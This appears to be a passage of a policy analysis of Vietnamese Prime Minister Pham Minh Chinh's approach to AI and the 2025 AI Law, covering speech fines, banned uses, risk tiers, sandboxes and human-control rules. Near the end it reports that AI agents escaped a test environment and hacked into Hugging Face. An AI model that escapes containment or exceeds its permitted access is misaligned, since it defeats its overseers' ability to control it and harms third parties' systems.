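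Smaller penalties include police fines of 5 to 10 million dong (about $190 to $380) for social media posts that criticised public policies or the police, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Vietnam 2025*. In November 2025, around the time Chinh attended the G20, police threatened and fined account owners over "false information" about deadly floods and the government's relief work.

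The government rejects this criticism. In August 2025 foreign ministry spokesperson Pham Thu Hang said an American report covering freedom of expression relied on "inaccurate and unverified information", according to VnExpress' *Vietnam says US human rights report paints 'unobjective' picture*. A year and a half earlier she had said that Vietnam "completely rejects" a Human Rights Watch report, according to Vietnam News Agency's *Dialogue with Human Rights Watch’s human rights reports*.

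The police ministry gave a fuller defence when the new Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2026, after Chinh had left office. Alam (2026), in *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect*, quotes the ministry's newspaper as saying that the law does not restrict freedom of speech "as stipulated by law", and that citizens may express their opinions online. The newspaper also compared the law to the European Union's Digital Services Act and Australia's online safety regulator. A campaigner at the human rights group ARTICLE 19 replied that those systems differ in purpose, scope and safeguards. The qualification "as stipulated by law" is a bigger weakness in the ministry's defence, because no law can restrict free speech if free speech means only the speech that the law permits.

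The harm from AI fakes is real, but a state could fight it with a narrower rule. Investigators can often establish whether a minister said the words in a video, but whether a post about flood relief is "distorted" depends on whose account of the relief effort officials accept. In June 2026 the police ministry announced a fine of 7.5 million dong, about $285, for photos suggesting that a heatwave had turned drying rice into popcorn. The photos were false, but they seem unlikely to have deceived anyone.

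### Did risk gain weight?

Chinh's warnings became more specific in 2025, but the main change is that he spoke about AI more often.

| Period | How AI appears in his reported remarks | Dangers he connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Investment, training and chips, mostly in talks with Nvidia | None |
| 2024 | A force shaping the world's future, and something the state must manage | None specified, though young people asked him and his ministers about jobs and data protection |
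| 2025 | A subject at three international meetings, and a security issue at home | Loss of jobs and creativity, unequal access, governance gaps, crime |

His audiences account for part of the difference. In 2023 his main audience was Nvidia. In 2025 he discussed AI in Kuala Lumpur, Rio and Johannesburg, at sessions with AI in their titles, so the organisers had chosen the subject. His 2023 speech to the UN General Assembly is a closer comparison, and it didn't mention AI. But AI wasn't the set theme there, and without a prompt he might not have mentioned it in 2025 either.

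The September 2025 conference is the best evidence of a real change. It was about general national security and its audience was Vietnamese, yet Chinh still described AI as a challenge. His March 2023 warning about "bad and toxic information" had no reported link to AI. But five weeks after the September conference, at the cybercrime signing, he again listed AI among the signs of progress.

In his reported speeches of 2025, Chinh did not propose giving anything up to reduce AI risk, for instance by delaying a use of AI until it was shown to be safe. One would expect such a proposal if risk had gained weight against growth. He asked other governments for standards and rich countries for help, and in January 2026 he asked his own ministries for a report on jobs.

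## How far did Vietnam's AI law follow his approach?

The AI Law contains most of what Chinh had asked for. It bans harmful uses of AI rather than any use that officials find hard to supervise, and a successful trial can count towards a product's approval. It leaves many details to government decrees and requires people to keep control of AI systems. It differs from his approach mainly in requiring high-risk systems to pass an assessment before anyone uses them, whereas Chinh wanted officials to do more of their checking afterwards. The news reports of the bill's passage don't quote him on its contents, so it is unclear how much he was responsible for the similarities.

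### Chinh's part in the law

Chinh's government commissioned the law and sent it to the National Assembly, while the Ministry of Science and Technology drafted it under Minister Nguyen Manh Hung. The ministry received the task in late August 2025, about ten weeks after the Assembly had passed the Digital Technology Industry Law, which has its own chapter on AI. Nguyen and Do (2025) write in *Vietnam's draft AI Law* that the ministry "rushed the draft out" by late September. The public had until 20 October to comment. The justice ministry's legal appraisal (Bộ Tư pháp, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, 2025) is dated 18 October, two days before the comment period closed.

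The closest Chinh is reported to have come to commenting on the AI bill was on 15 October, when he and the Assembly's chairman prepared for a session with 50 laws on its agenda. They discussed AI among other subjects. According to Việt Nam News' *PM, NA Chairman co-chair conference preparing for 15th legislature’s 10th session* (2025), Chinh asked ministers to draft laws both better and faster, so that the Politburo's recent resolutions would take effect without delay. He was talking about all the bills, and a ministry with two months to write Vietnam's first AI law would have struggled to meet both demands.

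The government's formal submission, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Chính phủ, 2025), is dated 7 November. *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued* (Bảo Bình, 2025) reports that Nguyen Manh Hung signed it with Chinh's authorisation. The same article describes the law's core spirit as "not to tighten management". This sounds like Chinh, but the explanation came from Ho Duc Thang, who heads the science ministry's digital technology institute.

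The draft also stated that AI must serve humans and not replace them, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence hoped to create enough space for AI*. Chinh had said much the same in Rio that July. The drafters may have taken the idea from him, or both may have used a phrase already common among officials.

The AI Law repealed the earlier law's AI chapter two months after that chapter took effect, which fits his willingness to amend new laws quickly.

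### What the law bans

The Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025. Its text, Quốc hội's *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025) (Quốc hội is the National Assembly), lists six groups of prohibited acts in Article 7. The longest entry forbids anyone to develop, supply, deploy or use AI for these purposes:

- doing anything that other laws already prohibit
- imitating real people or events to deceive or manipulate people, deliberately and systematically, with serious harm to their rights
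- exploiting the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, such as children, the elderly and people with disabilities
- making or spreading fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order

The other groups cover hijacking AI systems to break the law, using data illegally, disabling human oversight, hiding information that companies must disclose, and using research or testing as a pretext for illegal acts.

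These bans don't contradict Chinh's objection to "if it cannot be managed, ban it". That habit leads officials to ban what they don't understand, whereas these bans cover specific harmful uses that lawmakers can describe. For example, a film studio may use voice-cloning software to dub an actor even if officials don't yet understand the technology, but a gang that uses it to pose as someone's daughter and ask for money breaks the law.

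The bill was closer than the law to the habit Chinh disliked. The 10 October version, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), had a top tier of "unacceptable risk" for systems capable of serious, irreparable harm to human rights, national security or public order, and Article 14 banned the whole tier. An official who didn't understand a product could have argued that it was capable of such harm. Nguyen Manh Hung was still proposing this tier on 17 November, according to The Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. Four days later a deputy, Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga, objected that none of the draft's 36 articles specified prohibited behaviour, as Việt Nam News' *National Assembly sets legal framework to guide responsible AI growth* (2025) reported.

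The final text drops the banned top tier and prohibits certain conduct instead. Some accounts, such as JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law*, wrongly describe the tier as part of the law.

The law also dropped three of the October draft's specific bans, which covered social scoring, large face-recognition databases built from illegally collected images, and AI used to oppose the state. Losing the last one made little difference to the authorities, because Article 7 still forbids using AI for anything that other laws prohibit. But social scoring is now illegal only where another rule forbids it.

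The ban on fake content is the least well defined. Officials must predict whether a post "could" endanger public order, and Vietnam's police have already fined people for "false information" about floods. The clause leaves the technology legal but gives officials wide discretion over what people make with it.

### Risk levels and checks before release

The law has three risk levels. Providers, meaning those who put a system on the market or into use under their own name, classify their own systems. They can ask the science ministry for guidance if they are unsure.

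| Level | Which systems | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Could do significant damage to life, health, rights, public interests or national security | Provider notifies the ministry; system must pass a conformity assessment | Risk management, activity logs, human oversight, periodic inspections |
| Medium | Could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | Provider notifies the ministry | Disclosure and labels; officials rely on reports, sample checks or independent reviews |
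| Low | All others | Provider classifies the system | Officials step in after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. The prime minister draws up a list of systems that a registered outside body must certify. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves.

Businesses had objected to pre-release checks on 15 October, at a workshop that the chamber of commerce VCCI organised with the ministry and an Assembly committee, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development*. Tran Van Tri, who directs LuatVietnam, a legal information company with its own AI assistant, asked in *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Trần, 2025) for more flexible checks that would not delay products. Tran Vu Ha Minh of FPT Software, a large Vietnamese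 technology company, thought self-classification could also be a heavy burden, partly because the draft did not define the technical file that companies had to keep. The FPT paper, *Ý kiến đóng góp về dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Trần), suggested a simple notification instead of strict licensing, and a transition of perhaps 12 to 18 months for existing systems.

The law gave companies the transition period they wanted. Systems already in operation when it took effect on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance. Start-ups and small firms also get help with the cost of assessments. But the law kept the checks before release, and providers of medium-risk systems must now notify the ministry, whereas the October draft had only encouraged them to register.

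This is the law's clearest conflict with what Chinh had asked for, and it could even bring back the ban he opposed. If a product needs outside certification and no registered body knows how to test it, the company cannot release it because the state isn't ready. Still, if a system that recommends cancer treatment has a fault, finding it after release is too late for some patients. Limiting outside certification to a list is a sensible compromise if the list stays short.

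The labelling rules improved more. Tran Van Tri had complained that the draft did not make clear how much AI use would trigger a label. The draft required a label on any published text, image, audio or video that AI had generated or significantly altered, which could have included a press release polished with a chatbot. Under the final law, providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images and video, but not on text. Those who publish AI content must tell the public if it could mislead people about whether events or people are real. Imitations of real people's faces or voices need a visible label, with some flexibility for films and art.

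### Trials, money and decrees

The final law meets Chinh's demand for room to experiment better than the October draft did. Under that draft, a sandbox trial could only gather data for a later assessment and could not replace certification. Under Article 21 of the final law, authorities may accept a trial's results as a conformity assessment or use them to reduce a company's other duties. A successful trial can therefore lead directly to wider use, as Chinh had proposed. The first draft would also have delayed the sandbox until 12 months after the law took effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam releasing draft AI law for comprehensive AI governance framework* (2025). The final law has no such delay.

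Article 21 also lets officials suspend or end a trial as soon as it threatens safety, security or people's rights. Chinh's reported proposal for one-year trials had no such safeguard. Whoever deploys a high-risk system must normally compensate the people it harms, even after following every rule. But the sandbox is governed by the science law, which can exempt participants from liability, so people harmed in a trial might not receive compensation.

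The law also creates a National AI Development Fund, a non-profit state fund outside the budget. It can accept the risk of failed projects and use shortened procedures for urgent ones. It gives priority to infrastructure, core technology, AI companies and training. Safety research is not on that list, though the government may add other purposes.

Chinh got the form of law he wanted. VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a framework law, and 18 of its 35 articles leave details to the government. These include how to classify risk, what high-risk providers must do, how the sandbox works and how to punish violations. Nong's *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises the lack of specific criteria for assigning systems to risk levels. The Assembly's science committee had asked for clearer criteria in November. Without them, a company reading the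 law alone may not know whether its product needs an assessment.

The October draft would have given the prime minister still more influence by making him chairman of a national AI committee. Nga questioned the committee's legal status and powers, and the final law does not include the committee.

### Keeping people in control

Article 4 states that AI does not replace human authority and responsibility, and that people must keep control of all of an AI system's decisions and actions and be able to intervene in them. This requirement is stronger than anything Chinh is reported to have said, because it concerns the AI system itself and not only how the state and companies supervise its development.

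"Every decision" is hard to take literally, since a spam filter makes thousands of decisions that nobody reviews. The law makes the principle a design requirement only for high-risk systems, whose providers must make it possible for people to oversee them and intervene. It does not specify how quickly a person must be able to stop a system or how to test this. A decree would have to supply those details.

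The law does not cover AI used only for defence, security or cryptography. A face-recognition system built solely for state security would therefore be exempt from the human-control rule, even though its mistakes could put someone in prison.

People subject to AI decisions also lost a protection. The October draft let anyone affected by a high-risk system's decision ask for an explanation of the data and reasoning behind it. The final law provides only for general information about how the system works. Nong notes that the law gives people no right to object to an automated decision or have a human review it. So although a bank must be able to overrule its credit-scoring system, a rejected customer cannot use this law to demand that it do so.

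Article 4 also does not address Chinh's most frequent warning, that AI might replace people at work. It protects human authority, but a company can keep people in charge and still dismiss most of its staff. The day before the vote, deputies were still asking for the bill to address employment (Nam Anh, 2025). The law provides for training AI specialists but has no programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

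### What his successor kept and added

Le Minh Hung, who succeeded Chinh in April 2026, kept the AI Law and the emphasis on growth. On 28 August he approved a new national AI strategy, eight months after the date by which Chinh's science minister had promised an update. Its goal is for Vietnam to rank in Southeast Asia's top three for AI research and development by 2030, one place higher than the old goal, and in Asia's top ten by 2045. Việt Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) lists other targets for 2030, including an AI economy worth about 6% of GDP and AI exports of around $5 billion. All officials and public employees should also be using AI at work every week by then, a target that measures how often they use AI but not whether it helps.

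The science ministry launched the AI portal on the same day. Since 1 March, the law had required providers of new medium- and high-risk systems to send their notifications through this portal, so for almost six months they could not comply with the requirement as written.

Security received more attention than in Chinh's instructions on AI that January. According to Bạch Dương (2026), in *PM orders establishment of National AI Security Framework*, Le Minh Hung told the police ministry on 6 August to develop a National AI Security Framework by 2027 and issue temporary guidelines on safe use of AI in state agencies by the end of 2026. He admitted that the country's cybersecurity capacity had not kept pace with new technology. He gave the order at a cybersecurity meeting, so the framework may deal mainly with attacks and data theft.

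In September 2026 reporters asked the science ministry about calls from abroad to slow AI down. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI models to be improved more slowly so that companies had time to make them safe, and the European Commission's president proposed working with other countries on testing and early warning. The ministry's digital institute replied that one incident did not show that AI in general had escaped human control. It said Vietnam would keep using AI for its benefits while improving safety in proportion to the risks, Việt Nam News reported in *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026).

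The institute cited the human-control rule and added that "legal liability does not shift to the machine". But liability only determines who pays after an accident, and the OpenAI incident raised the question of whether the developers could contain their system. The October draft had addressed this more directly. It required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and notify the authorities before release, and it let the state order such models off the Vietnamese market. The final law omits those rules and mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help build.
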